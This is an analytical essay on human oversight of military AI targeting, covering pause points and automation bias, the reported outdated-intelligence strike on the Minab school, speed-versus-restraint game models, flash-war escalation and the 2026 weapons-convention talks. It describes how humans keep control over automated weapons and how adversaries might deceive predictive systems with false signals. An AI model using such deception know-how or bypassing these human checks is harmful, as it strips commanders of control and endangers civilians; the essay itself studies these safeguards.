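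Simple arithmetic supports Amoroso and colleagues. Suppose a system raises one false alarm every ten years and a real attack comes once in a thousand years. About 99% of its alarms will be false, even though it is right on almost every day, so leaders can't safely skip checking an alarm, however good the system's record. But AI might speed up the checking, for instance by comparing the alarm with data from a separate satellite. Amoroso and colleagues have therefore shown that checking may use up the time gained, but not that it will.

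They call this kind of shortage "inherent" because the missile's flight time sets the limit. By contrast, they see the shortage in Gaza as "induced". Besides the reported 20-second reviews, they cite an unnamed Israeli source who told +972 Magazine that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". If those accounts are right, superiors created the deadline and could have removed it.

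On this basis, Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the reported practice broke the duty to take precautions. That is persuasive if the testimony is accurate, because a longer check seems feasible for a target that would still be there an hour later. They add that an army that knows its system is wrong in about 10% of cases accepts that it will attack people it may not lawfully attack. This second argument is weaker on its own, because the 10% describes the software's list, and an army could lawfully use a flawed list if its reviewers removed the errors. The argument therefore depends on the quality of the review, which the two sides dispute.

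One proposal is to design software that slows down high-stakes decisions and warns when a reviewer is probably relying on it too much. Armed forces would also state clearly who is responsible for what, and train people in "reflective skepticism". Preferably a treaty would require all this, with national military manuals as the fallback. Responsibility matters because a longer pause won't help an officer who expects to be blamed only for overruling the software. The officer's superiors would have to stop counting approvals and protect people who refuse for good reasons.

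### Limits set before the fighting

When the attack can't wait, people can still set limits beforehand. White (2026), of the US Army War College, argues in *Untying the OODA Loop* that armed forces are moving towards what he calls "predict-act". Software first merges observing and orienting into instant recognition, then begins to predict what the enemy will do, and finally acts automatically once its confidence in a prediction passes a preset level. White counts Aegis and the Phalanx gun among the systems that already work like this. In such systems, people set the conditions under which the machine acts but no longer decide whether to act.

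White thinks this shift is happening largely out of necessity, but he worries that such systems predict without understanding. An enemy could feed them false signals, and two automated forces could provoke each other. His example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs helped wipe about a trillion dollars off American shares within minutes.

He wants military networks to include "circuit-breakers" that alert commanders to possible deception. During the 2010 crash, according to the American regulators' report, an automatic five-second halt in one important futures market was followed by a recovery in prices there. Five seconds is too short for much deliberation, but the halt helped because it interrupted the programs and gave buyers a chance to return. However, the exchange could stop every trader in its market at once, and nobody has that authority over two armies.

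White also proposes that commanders state how confident the software must be before it acts, and raise that level when a mistake could start a war. The level should vary because the consequences do. If *B* is the benefit of acting when the prediction is right and *H* is the harm of acting when it is wrong, acting is worthwhile on average only if the probability that the prediction is right exceeds *H* / (*H* + *B*). This threshold is 50% if the harm and benefit are equal, and 99% if the harm is 99 times the benefit. For a ship that will sink unless it fires, the benefit may be 20 times the harm, which lowers the threshold to about 5%.

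The formula shows only the direction, because nobody can measure civilian deaths and military advantage in the same unit. It also assumes that the software's confidence is accurate. If predictions marked "99%" are right only 90% of the time, the system will make ten times as many mistakes as the commander agreed to. A clever deception could also lead the software to assign very high confidence to something false.

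When the data conflict, White would have the machine hold back by default, for instance by staying in "silent standby". Sharkey criticised the opposite arrangement, in which the attack goes ahead unless a person objects in time. Under White's default, if an aircraft looks like a hostile jet on radar but has an airliner's identification code, the machine doesn't attack until someone resolves the conflict. This suits most attacks but is dangerous in missile defence, where an enemy could jam one sensor to create a conflict and keep the defences from firing.

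The ICRC's proposed limits on how long and how widely an autonomous weapon may operate instead keep the situation close to the one the commander examined. Suppose a weapon searches a small area for military vehicles, and a civilian vehicle that it could mistake for one enters on average once every five hours. The chance that such a vehicle appears during the search is about 6% if the weapon searches for 20 minutes and about 45% if it searches for three hours. The commander may have deliberated equally well in both cases, but her judgment is much more likely to be out of date in the second.

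Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, don't accept that setting limits is enough. They would also let people set the machine's parameters and engagement criteria in advance, and would let it observe and carry out orders at its own speed. But they insist on direct human control at the moment of decision, and call giving that up for speed "an unacceptable exchange". White's approach is more realistic for a missile two kilometres away. For most targets on land, armed forces have time for direct human control, which covers the cases that the commander didn't foresee.

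### What pauses cost

The most obvious drawback of a delay is the reviewers' time it takes up, which is often less than it sounds. A 30-second delay on each of 1,000 targets takes up a little over eight hours in total, or 25 minutes for each reviewer in a team of 20. A ten-minute delay would take up 167 hours, or more than a full eight-hour working day for each reviewer, so an army would have to add reviewers or attack fewer targets. Whether it would then lose ground to a faster enemy is a separate question.

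People also dislike being slowed down. *Worth the Wait?* cites decades of research in which long and unpredictable delays frustrated computer users. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants considered the forcing designs more complex than advice shown immediately. Those who liked and trusted the system most tended to do worst when it was wrong, so an army that chose software based on operators' preferences might choose badly. People who enjoy hard thinking also gained more from the forcing designs than people who don't.

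Habituation may be the most serious problem, because it can turn a pause point into another routine approval. A reviewer who has clicked "I have checked for civilians" 200 times will soon click it without checking. *Who Does What?*, a review of how people use language models in decisions, notes that forcing functions may sometimes make automation bias worse, and mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors. In 2018 Vance and colleagues reported that people paid less and less attention to repeated computer security warnings, and that warnings that changed appearance held attention better.

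One option is to interrupt people less often, and only where they can help. In the second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, people working without the AI correctly judged 61.8% of the cases where it was wrong and unsure, but only 29.8% of those where it was wrong and confident. Pausing on the unsure cases would therefore have made the best use of their time. However, the researchers had deliberately given people some information that the AI lacked, and real reviewers may have no such advantage. Pausing only on unsure cases also lets the software's confident mistakes through unless something else, such as a high estimate of civilian harm, triggers a pause.

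Commanders could also make the checks unpredictable. White wants them to order random "cognitive audits", in which staff must reconstruct by hand the data and logic behind a machine's plan. Airports similarly insert pictures of imaginary weapons into the X-ray images that luggage screeners see. A targeting cell could insert wrong recommendations, with safeguards to keep them from reaching a weapon. If reviewers caught eight out of ten with a pause and five without it, the commander would know that the pause was working. If they caught five either way, she could drop the pause and use the time to check a second sensor.

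## Would faster people or a slower process have prevented the Minab school strike?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, and staff in Minab were calling parents to collect their children, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). A surviving teacher remembered the first missile hitting the school steps at about 11:16 and the second hitting the building less than a minute later.

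The best count of the dead comes from Airwars (2026), which compared names across dozens of sources. It identified 157 people, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and put the total at no more than 168. Minab's prosecutor reached almost the same figure in April, when he lowered the official toll from 168 to 156, including a six-month-old fetus. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* gives a higher figure from Iranian state media, 168 children and 14 teachers, which seems to count everyone in the earlier total as a child.

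The United States has not officially accepted responsibility, but the evidence against it is strong. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the naval base beside the school. A weapons analyst quoted in Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) said no other country in the war uses Tomahawks. Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

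### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of the base, which Amnesty International (2026) identifies as the compound of a coastal missile brigade of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show Iran walled the school off between 2013 and 2016. Separate entrances appeared by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The strikes also hit a clinic that Iran had walled off from the base more recently.

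Anyone can check those images, but the account of what went wrong inside the American system comes from officials, mostly unnamed, who described an unpublished inquiry and classified databases. They told reporters that Central Command took the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) records that still listed the building as a naval facility. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several more times, but nobody corrected the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years late.

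In July, CNN's sources said the software staff use to develop targets had repeatedly warned that intelligence on Iran was old and needed rechecking, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

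Several news organisations have reported the outdated record, and the satellite images are consistent with it. Fewer have reported the bypassed warnings. Reporters may share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Their estimates of the information's age range from seven years to more than ten.

The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its inquiry. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April, and Central Command kept it. By early July, Central Command had not ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant imagery. One official told CNN that the inquiry had replaced that stage. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports that in October advisers to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told staff the report would be withheld until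 after the November elections, although it had been almost finished for months. The Democrats won control of Congress and have promised to investigate Hegseth's handling of the Pentagon, according to CNA's *Hegseth vows to keep fighting from Pentagon, defends Iran war* (2026). There was still no news of the report's release by early December. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility within a month.

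### Human error or haste?

In a March Semafor article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) blamed the thousands of people who compile target lists. His sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, said that the base was probably on a list the United States had built up over decades, and that AI was mostly helping to find unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. They could have noticed the new walls by comparing old and new images, or found the school on the internet, where even a list of Iranian businesses included it. Albergotti thinks AI would probably not have made this mistake.

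Much of this describes how the armed forces usually select targets, and his sources didn't know whether anyone had asked for a computer comparison of the images. To do better than people, software would also have needed those images or access to the internet. Defense One (2026) reports that Maven generates targets partly from classified data that probably includes the DIA's databases. Software given only the wrong entry would probably have repeated the mistake.

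Bloomberg reported a longer list of causes in September, based on officials familiar with the Pentagon inquiry. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, summarises them as outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. The first two match Albergotti's account. The claim about AI is the hardest to assess, because no public account identifies an AI output that led anyone to attack this building. Amnesty International USA complained that it had no further information about AI's part in the decision, and noted that even the head of Anthropic, whose language model was part of Maven, did not know whether the armed forces had used the model to select targets in Iran.

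Some former officials also blame staff cuts. Hegseth cut the teams that help commanders avoid civilian harm by 90%, which left Central Command with one person assigned to the job, according to Michigan Public. Wes Bryant, who used to work in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the office's work on updating the no-strike lists. But he also said the list was already well known to be out of date, and the analyst's note had been in the wrong system since 2019. The cuts therefore can't explain how the error arose, but they did remove people who might have found it. Nobody knows whether those people would have checked the Minab site before the strike.

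These explanations are compatible. Years of poor record-keeping explain why the entry was wrong, and haste may explain why nobody corrected it before the attack. The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade had a similar cause, long before targeting software like Maven existed.

Burak Oktenli puts more weight on speed in *The Hour That Worked*, a guest commentary for RUSI. He compares the campaign with the American attack on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, where planners had matched each weapon to its target in advance. He grants that a few sites watched for years are easier to strike accurately than a list of a thousand. But in his view the Minab strike went wrong because no step required anyone to ask whether the old data was still accurate, and compressing the process to seconds had removed the time when somebody would have asked.

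He seems right about the missing obligation but less so about the time. If CNN's sources are correct, the software did flag the question, and commanders could proceed without answering it. If Albergotti's are correct, reviewers had a day or two. American doctrine also includes target vetting, a separate check of the intelligence behind a target, but makes it optional. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official called skipping that check before the first day of a campaign unthinkable. It is still unclear whether Central Command carried it out. The building could not move, and the United States and Israel chose the day of the attack, so the time pressure came from their own plan.

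### Changing one thing at a time

If the officials' account is right, the people who approved the strike did not know the most important fact, that the building was a school, so they fail the first condition of the working test however much time they had. The table shows what would probably have happened if one part of the process had been different, except for one row, which describes what reportedly happened.

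| Part of the process | What the approver would have had | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| A faster or more alert approver | The same database entry | The same approval, sooner |
| A bare delay before approval | The same database entry | The same approval, later |
| A warning that commanders may bypass (reported) | The same entry, marked as old | The strike goes ahead |
| A required look at recent images | Walls, separate entrances, a play area | A question, if the reviewer recognises them |
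| A required search of public sources | The school's name, perhaps its location | A question, if the search finds the right building |
| A link between the analyst's tool and the database | The note from 2019 | Removal from the list, if someone reads the note |

With a stimulant or a brain interface, the approver would have made the same wrong decision faster. Enhancing the analysts who studied the images might have helped more. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the walls and the play area were already there. A sharper observer who knew what a school looks like from above could have noticed them. Using brain signals to flag images might not have helped, because someone searching for missile launchers may not respond to a playground.

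A delay alone would not have improved the decision, but it might have saved lives by luck. Many parents said they had half an hour or less between the first call from the school and the explosion. With another hour, more of them would have reached their children, and the missiles might have hit a nearly empty building.

If commanders bypassed the warnings because they were in a hurry, extra time before the approval might have let staff do the checks. Suppose an analyst needs 15 minutes to compare a recent image with the database entry and search public sources. Checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or one eight-hour day for 32 analysts. That is a lot of work for a small targeting cell, but not for armed forces preparing for a war. Leaving out one doubtful building would also have done little to weaken the attack, which hit at least five buildings in the compound.

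A recent image would have been the most useful addition because it could have shown both the school and the clinic, whereas the note from 2019 was too old to mention the clinic. It still might not have prevented the strike, since a reviewer who trusted the database could have mistaken the play area for a sports ground on the base. An online search might also have missed the school. The people who found it online afterwards knew what they were looking for, and more than 30 schools in Iran have the same name. An enemy who learned that a web page protects a building could also invent schools, so a match should lead to a closer look, perhaps from a drone, rather than automatically removing the building from the target list.

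The reported warnings also suggest that a pause point has to stop the process by default, because a commander who can click past a warning will be tempted to do so when targets are due. If most entries for Iran carried the same warning, it would not have helped commanders decide which to check first, but nobody has said publicly how many did. A rule that no building may stay on the list without a recent image would have removed the temptation to click past warnings, although commanders would have needed enough analysts to apply it.

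The Minab strike shows that human approval can fail to stop a false record from leading to an attack, but one case can't show how often that happens or whether AI has made it more or less common. Reporters investigated Minab because so many children died there, and they would probably never have heard about a strike on an empty warehouse that the database listed as a barracks. To measure the effect of AI, researchers would need to know how many of the campaign's targets had wrong entries, how many other errors reviewers caught in time, and the same figures for a campaign without the software.

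### What Central Command changed

Central Command has since combined faster machine checks with a slower procedure. It made dozens of changes to Maven with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff use more public information about civilian activity near a target. They also have stricter procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

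The two kinds of change could support each other. Software can compare thousands of old and new images far faster than analysts can, and the stricter procedures should give someone time to examine what it finds. But the published account does not specify whether commanders may ignore the software's flags. If they may, the flags would have the same weakness as the earlier warnings.

Maven also cannot correct the official database. If an analyst removes a school from one list but nobody edits its database entry, the school could reappear on the next list, or on a list that another headquarters makes without Maven.

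Analysts may also check less carefully when the software raises no flag. Suppose ten of 1,000 targets are really civilian and analysts working alone would find five of them. If the software finds eight and the analysts stop checking unflagged targets, three more civilian targets are caught than before. But if the software finds only four, one fewer is caught, unless the analysts keep checking the unflagged targets.

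Central Command could find out which case applies by running the new checks on old entries for buildings whose use has changed. It has published no such results. The test would need buildings the engineers had not studied while developing the checks, because they already know the answer for Minab.

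## Does the side that slows down lose?

Central Command can take longer to check planned targets when it chooses the day of the attack, but a stronger enemy might not leave it that choice. The objection to slowing down is that a side that makes its machines wait for a person will lose to one that doesn't, so the delay will have protected nobody.

A hypothetical duel shows how the slower side could lose. Two missile batteries detect each other at the same moment, and a missile takes 20 seconds to fly between them. The first battery fires automatically after 10 seconds. The second needs another 30 seconds for an officer's approval, so it would fire after 40. The first battery's missile lands after 30 seconds and destroys the second battery before it can fire. In a larger battle the damage grows, because each launcher lost early is one fewer to fire back. If the winner is the side that cares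 less about civilians, the pause could lead to more deaths than it prevented. The second side also can't rely on its rival's promise to wait, because a weapon that needs approval looks the same from a distance as one that doesn't.

### "Speed wins"

American military leaders made speed the centre of their AI policy in 2026. On 9 January Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He also told senior leaders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", presumably meaning systems that might not do quite what their users intend.

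Other officials share this view. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. In the Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy*, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink calls carrying out his service's plan "not optional". In June, President Trump directed the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and a memo sets deadlines for it (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

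Most of the January strategy concerns how fast the armed forces adopt and update AI, rather than how long an officer spends on each target. Hegseth wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. An army could meet that deadline and still give reviewers ten minutes for each target. But one of his seven priority projects would develop AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", and he ordered monthly reports on the "operational cycle-time" of all seven. A manager on that project who adds a pause point will probably have to report a longer cycle time.

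### When a pause costs little

The duel ends differently if the missile takes 60 seconds to arrive. The second battery fires after 40 seconds, 30 seconds before the first missile lands, so both sides lose their batteries, as they would have without the pause. With everything else equal, the pause changes the outcome only if it lasts longer than the missile's flight.

Many attacks are on targets that can't fire back, such as bridges, so ten more minutes of checking seldom hurts the attacker. Fast targeting didn't end the war with Iran either, since the fighting continued for months after Central Command had reportedly struck most of its target list. The objection that the slower side loses is therefore strongest in missile defence and in fights between two highly automated forces, where a pause before each shot could be fatal.

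Fast mistakes also do harm that a count of targets leaves out. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 killed two allies. After NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, China suspended military talks with the United States, crowds attacked the American embassy in Beijing, and Washington later agreed to pay $28 million for the damage in Belgrade. Neither mistake was decisive. Britain stayed in the war in Iraq, and Yugoslavia gave in to NATO about a month after the embassy bombing.

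Mistakes can do an army more harm in an insurgency. Luke Condra and colleagues estimated in 2010 that when international forces in Afghanistan caused two civilian casualties, the average district had about six more violent incidents over the next six weeks. This finding may not apply to a war between regular armies, whose soldiers can't decide from week to week whether to fight. A fast army that makes few mistakes would also avoid most of this harm.

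### The Flash Crash

Even a side that wins most of its duels risks a fight that neither side wanted. The best-documented case of fast machines causing a result nobody intended comes from the stock market.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on an index of large American companies. According to a joint report that two American regulators published that September, the firm had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and began passing them back and forth. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster, although few traders really wanted to buy. In one 14-second stretch, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started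 with.

The price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes before the exchange's automatic five-second halt interrupted the selling. By then the selling had spread to individual shares, a few of which traded at a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, and regulators introduced automatic halts for any share whose price moves too sharply. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing large orders he meant to cancel, which prosecutors said had contributed to the crash. So deception may have played a part as well as bad luck.

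Two armed forces could fall into a similar spiral. Suppose one side's software detects a radar switching on and sends interceptors closer. The other side's software treats the interceptors as a threat and switches on more radars. Each program follows rules its commanders approved, and within a minute one of them fires. Paul Scharre has called this a "flash war". In a game that Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND described in 2020, players used highly automated forces in an imagined crisis in Asia, and the speed of the machines led to escalation the players had not intended. A game can show that such a spiral is possible but not how likely it is.

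The analogy fails in an important way, because no exchange oversees a war. Two enemies would have to agree on a halt in advance, and each would fear the other might use it to strike. Nor can anyone undo a missile strike the way exchanges could cancel the worst trades. But automation sometimes calms a crisis. If a ship's gun automatically destroys a stray missile before it kills anyone, leaders have less reason to retaliate.

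### A two-player model

A simple model combines the advantage of speed with the risk of an accidental war. Two rivals each choose full speed or a pause for human judgment. If only one chooses full speed, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. Each side loses 1,000 in a war that neither wanted. The risk of such a war is zero if both pause and 0.2% if one is fast, which is an average loss of 2 for each side (0.002 × 1,000). On average, the fast side therefore gains 8 and the pausing side loses 12.

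If both are fast, neither has an advantage and only the risk counts. The table gives one side's average result.

| This side's choice | Rival pauses | Rival is fast, 0.5% risk if both are fast | Rival is fast, 2% risk if both are fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −12 | −12 |
| Full speed | 8 | −5 | −20 |

At the 0.5% risk, full speed is better if the rival pauses (8 against 0) and also if the rival is fast (−5 against −12). Each side therefore chooses speed whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with −5 when they could have had 0 if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The objection is right here that pausing alone is a mistake, but that doesn't make the race good for either side.

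With a 2% risk, full speed against a fast rival gives −20, so pausing is better even though it means losing the advantage. At 1.2%, the two choices are equal, and both give −12. But full speed is still better against a rival that pauses, so each side wants the other to give way, as in the game of chicken. A government may try to force its rival to pause by making its own forces automatic and saying so publicly. If both governments do this, they get the worst result in the table.

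These numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows whether the risk of an accidental war between automated forces is nearer to 0.5% or 2%. Two governments that disagree about that risk may believe they are playing different games.

The size of the advantage matters as much as the risk. Suppose that for attacks on bridges and barracks, speed is worth only 1 instead of 10, with the same risk of an accident. Being fast alone then brings −1, being fast together brings −5, and pausing alone brings −3. Pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does, even at the 0.5% risk, so an armed force can slow down in such attacks without waiting for anyone to agree. The risk of an accident may also be lower for such attacks, which would weaken this result.

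### Making restraint mutual

Where speed is worth more, each side needs a reason to expect the other to pause and keep pausing. If the rivals face each other repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can provide that reason. At the 0.5% risk, a side that breaks a mutual pause gains 8. If its rival then switches to full speed for good, the first side loses 5 in every later round, which erases the gain within two rounds. But if the rival takes three rounds to notice, the first side gains 24, and retaliation takes five rounds to erase it. The threat also fails if the first round decides the war.

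A government can change a weapon's software overnight, which makes the change hard to notice quickly. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that every weapon keep a record of each attack, including the order a person gave. The state would publish a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. After a disputed attack, inspectors could ask for the record and check it against the code. They would learn whether an officer took three seconds or ten minutes to approve the strike. The method can't prove that the officer thought about it, and a state could leave some weapons out of the scheme.

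A limit on distance is easier to check than a limit on software. Two navies could agree to keep armed drones at least 50 km from each other's ships. By the radar formula used earlier, a ship's radar at a height of 16 metres could detect a drone flying at 100 metres before it crossed that line. At 50 metres per second, the drone would then need nearly 17 minutes to reach the ship, which is enough time to call the other side. However, a missile at 1,000 metres per second would cover the same distance in 50 seconds. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is a partial precedent. Under it, the American and Soviet navies accepted limits on how they manoeuvred near each other and banned simulated attacks on each other's ships.

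A hotline works too slowly to prevent the first exchange of fire, but it may stop a second. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours. In the model, a hotline reduces the loss from an accident, which can make speed the better choice again because both sides have less to lose. If it halves the loss to 500, then at the 2% risk two fast sides lose 10 each, while a side that pauses alone loses 11. Hotlines are still worth having, since an accident may happen anyway, but they work best alongside limits on the weapons.

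Leaders can also make promises that nobody verifies. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side could inspect the other's systems, but neither has much to gain from letting a machine start a nuclear war, so the promise is easier to believe than one about drones. In July 2026 the head of the UN's disarmament research institute urged the two countries to talk more about military AI (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*).

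### Does Directive 3000.09 still stand?

A country can set its own rules without foreign agreement. The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. It exempts from this review some human-supervised defences against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for operators to handle, so American policy already treats a ship under missile attack differently from most other cases.

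The directive probably still stands, though the evidence is indirect. In July 2026 Tan called for an update to the Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons, which would make little sense if Hegseth had withdrawn the document that contains them. Hegseth's January strategy doesn't mention the directive.

But the strategy could weaken the directive without replacing it. Hegseth ordered his chief digital and AI office to bring existing AI policy into line with the strategy. He also lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid use of AI, and he created a board that meets monthly and may waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The directive isn't a statute, so the board could excuse particular weapons from the reviews while the directive remained in force. It couldn't waive the rules in the Senate committee's draft defence bill if Congress passed them into law.

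### The review conference of November 2026

A treaty could bind several rivals at once. In the model, a penalty for speed, such as sanctions or the loss of allies, would make pausing the better choice for both sides at either level of risk if it were worth more than 8. States had a chance to start negotiating such a treaty at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026.

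The convention dates from 1980 and has five protocols, each on one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a new protocol for autonomous weapons, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

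All 128 parties had to agree, so each had a veto. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. He works for an organisation that wants a treaty, but he records the successive wordings in detail. A clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". Overnight on Friday the protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three delegates had removed them.

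The conference finally told its expert group to spend 2027 and 2028 working to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States will decide later whether the instrument will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", while campaigners complained of two more years of delay. The group will at least have a text to work on, but any state can still block a binding result.

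Russia led the resistance. It argued that the law of war already governs these weapons, and it raised repeated procedural objections, as Jurist reports. Løvold heard from other delegates that the head of the Russian delegation said he had no instructions to accept any negotiations.

The United States preferred voluntary norms. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarises a Guardian report in which diplomats said the American delegates, unlike the Russians, were trying to find a consensus. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reports that Israel also opposes binding rules.

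China's position is harder to determine. Bot Mutiny's summary lists it among the states that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. But in a 2018 paper China defined unacceptable weapons very narrowly, requiring, for example, that they be impossible to switch off. A ban on such weapons would hardly have restricted its forces, so it may be giving up little by supporting one. American delegates also said that Xi and Trump had discussed human control over autonomous weapons that week. An understanding between the two leaders could do more to slow a race between their countries than a treaty that one of them refused to sign.

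Supporters of a treaty were in the majority in every count, though the totals differ. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* covers the first half of the conference, and Jurist notes that the 98 include states merely open to negotiating. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the same campaign claims 130 supporters worldwide and about a dozen opponents. The opponents include some of the countries most likely to use such weapons on a large scale.

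During the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that states must act now to preserve meaningful human control. Afterwards it regretted that states had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Since 2021 it has asked for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users can't sufficiently predict. It would allow others with human supervision and limits on their targets, duration and area of use. A gun that shoots down missiles over open sea could meet those conditions, so the ICRC is not asking navies to accept a slower defence against missiles.

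Supporters could now negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. This would avoid the veto, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties. A treaty without them might still shame them into some restraint, though it couldn't assure any of the three that the other two were pausing.

A treaty on autonomous weapons could also fail to address hurried human approval, unless governments extended the rules to decision-support systems or at least required that operators have enough time and information to make a real decision.

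### Would enhancing operators start another race?

Some armed forces may hope to keep human judgment without losing speed by making their operators faster. If enhanced pilots gave one side an advantage, its rival would want them too. Suppose that being the only side with enhancement is worth 10, that the other side loses 10, and that the expense and the risks to soldiers' health count as 4 against any side that enhances. A side that enhances alone gets 6, and its rival gets −10. If both enhance, the advantage cancels out and each gets −4. Enhancing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had enhanced, even if no accident occurs.

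The model assumes that enhancement works, but trials of brain stimulation haven't reliably shown that it does. A race could begin anyway, since governments act on what they think their rivals are doing. Davis, Dajee and Bhayana already cite Chinese and Russian programmes as a reason for the United States to hurry. This has a precedent in the Second World War, when German, British and American forces all gave amphetamines to some of their men. The historian Nicolas Rasmussen argues that Allied researchers found little evidence that amphetamine improved tired men's performance more than caffeine did, and that the armed forces adopted it largely because it raised confidence and morale.

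Restraint in enhancing soldiers would be harder to verify than restraint in weapons. Inspectors can examine a drone, but checking for a drug means testing soldiers' blood, and an implant may be there for medical reasons. Some enhancements are also hard to undo, since removing a pilot's implant means another operation, while an air force can reinstall old software quickly.

The race might not stay between people, either. If one side's pilots learn to approve attacks in four seconds instead of five, the other side can enhance its own pilots or speed up its software. Speeding up software is usually cheaper, and people may soon reach a limit. Pilots who took the drug or accepted the implant would then be too slow again, and their commanders would face the same choice between removing them from the decision and slowing the machines.
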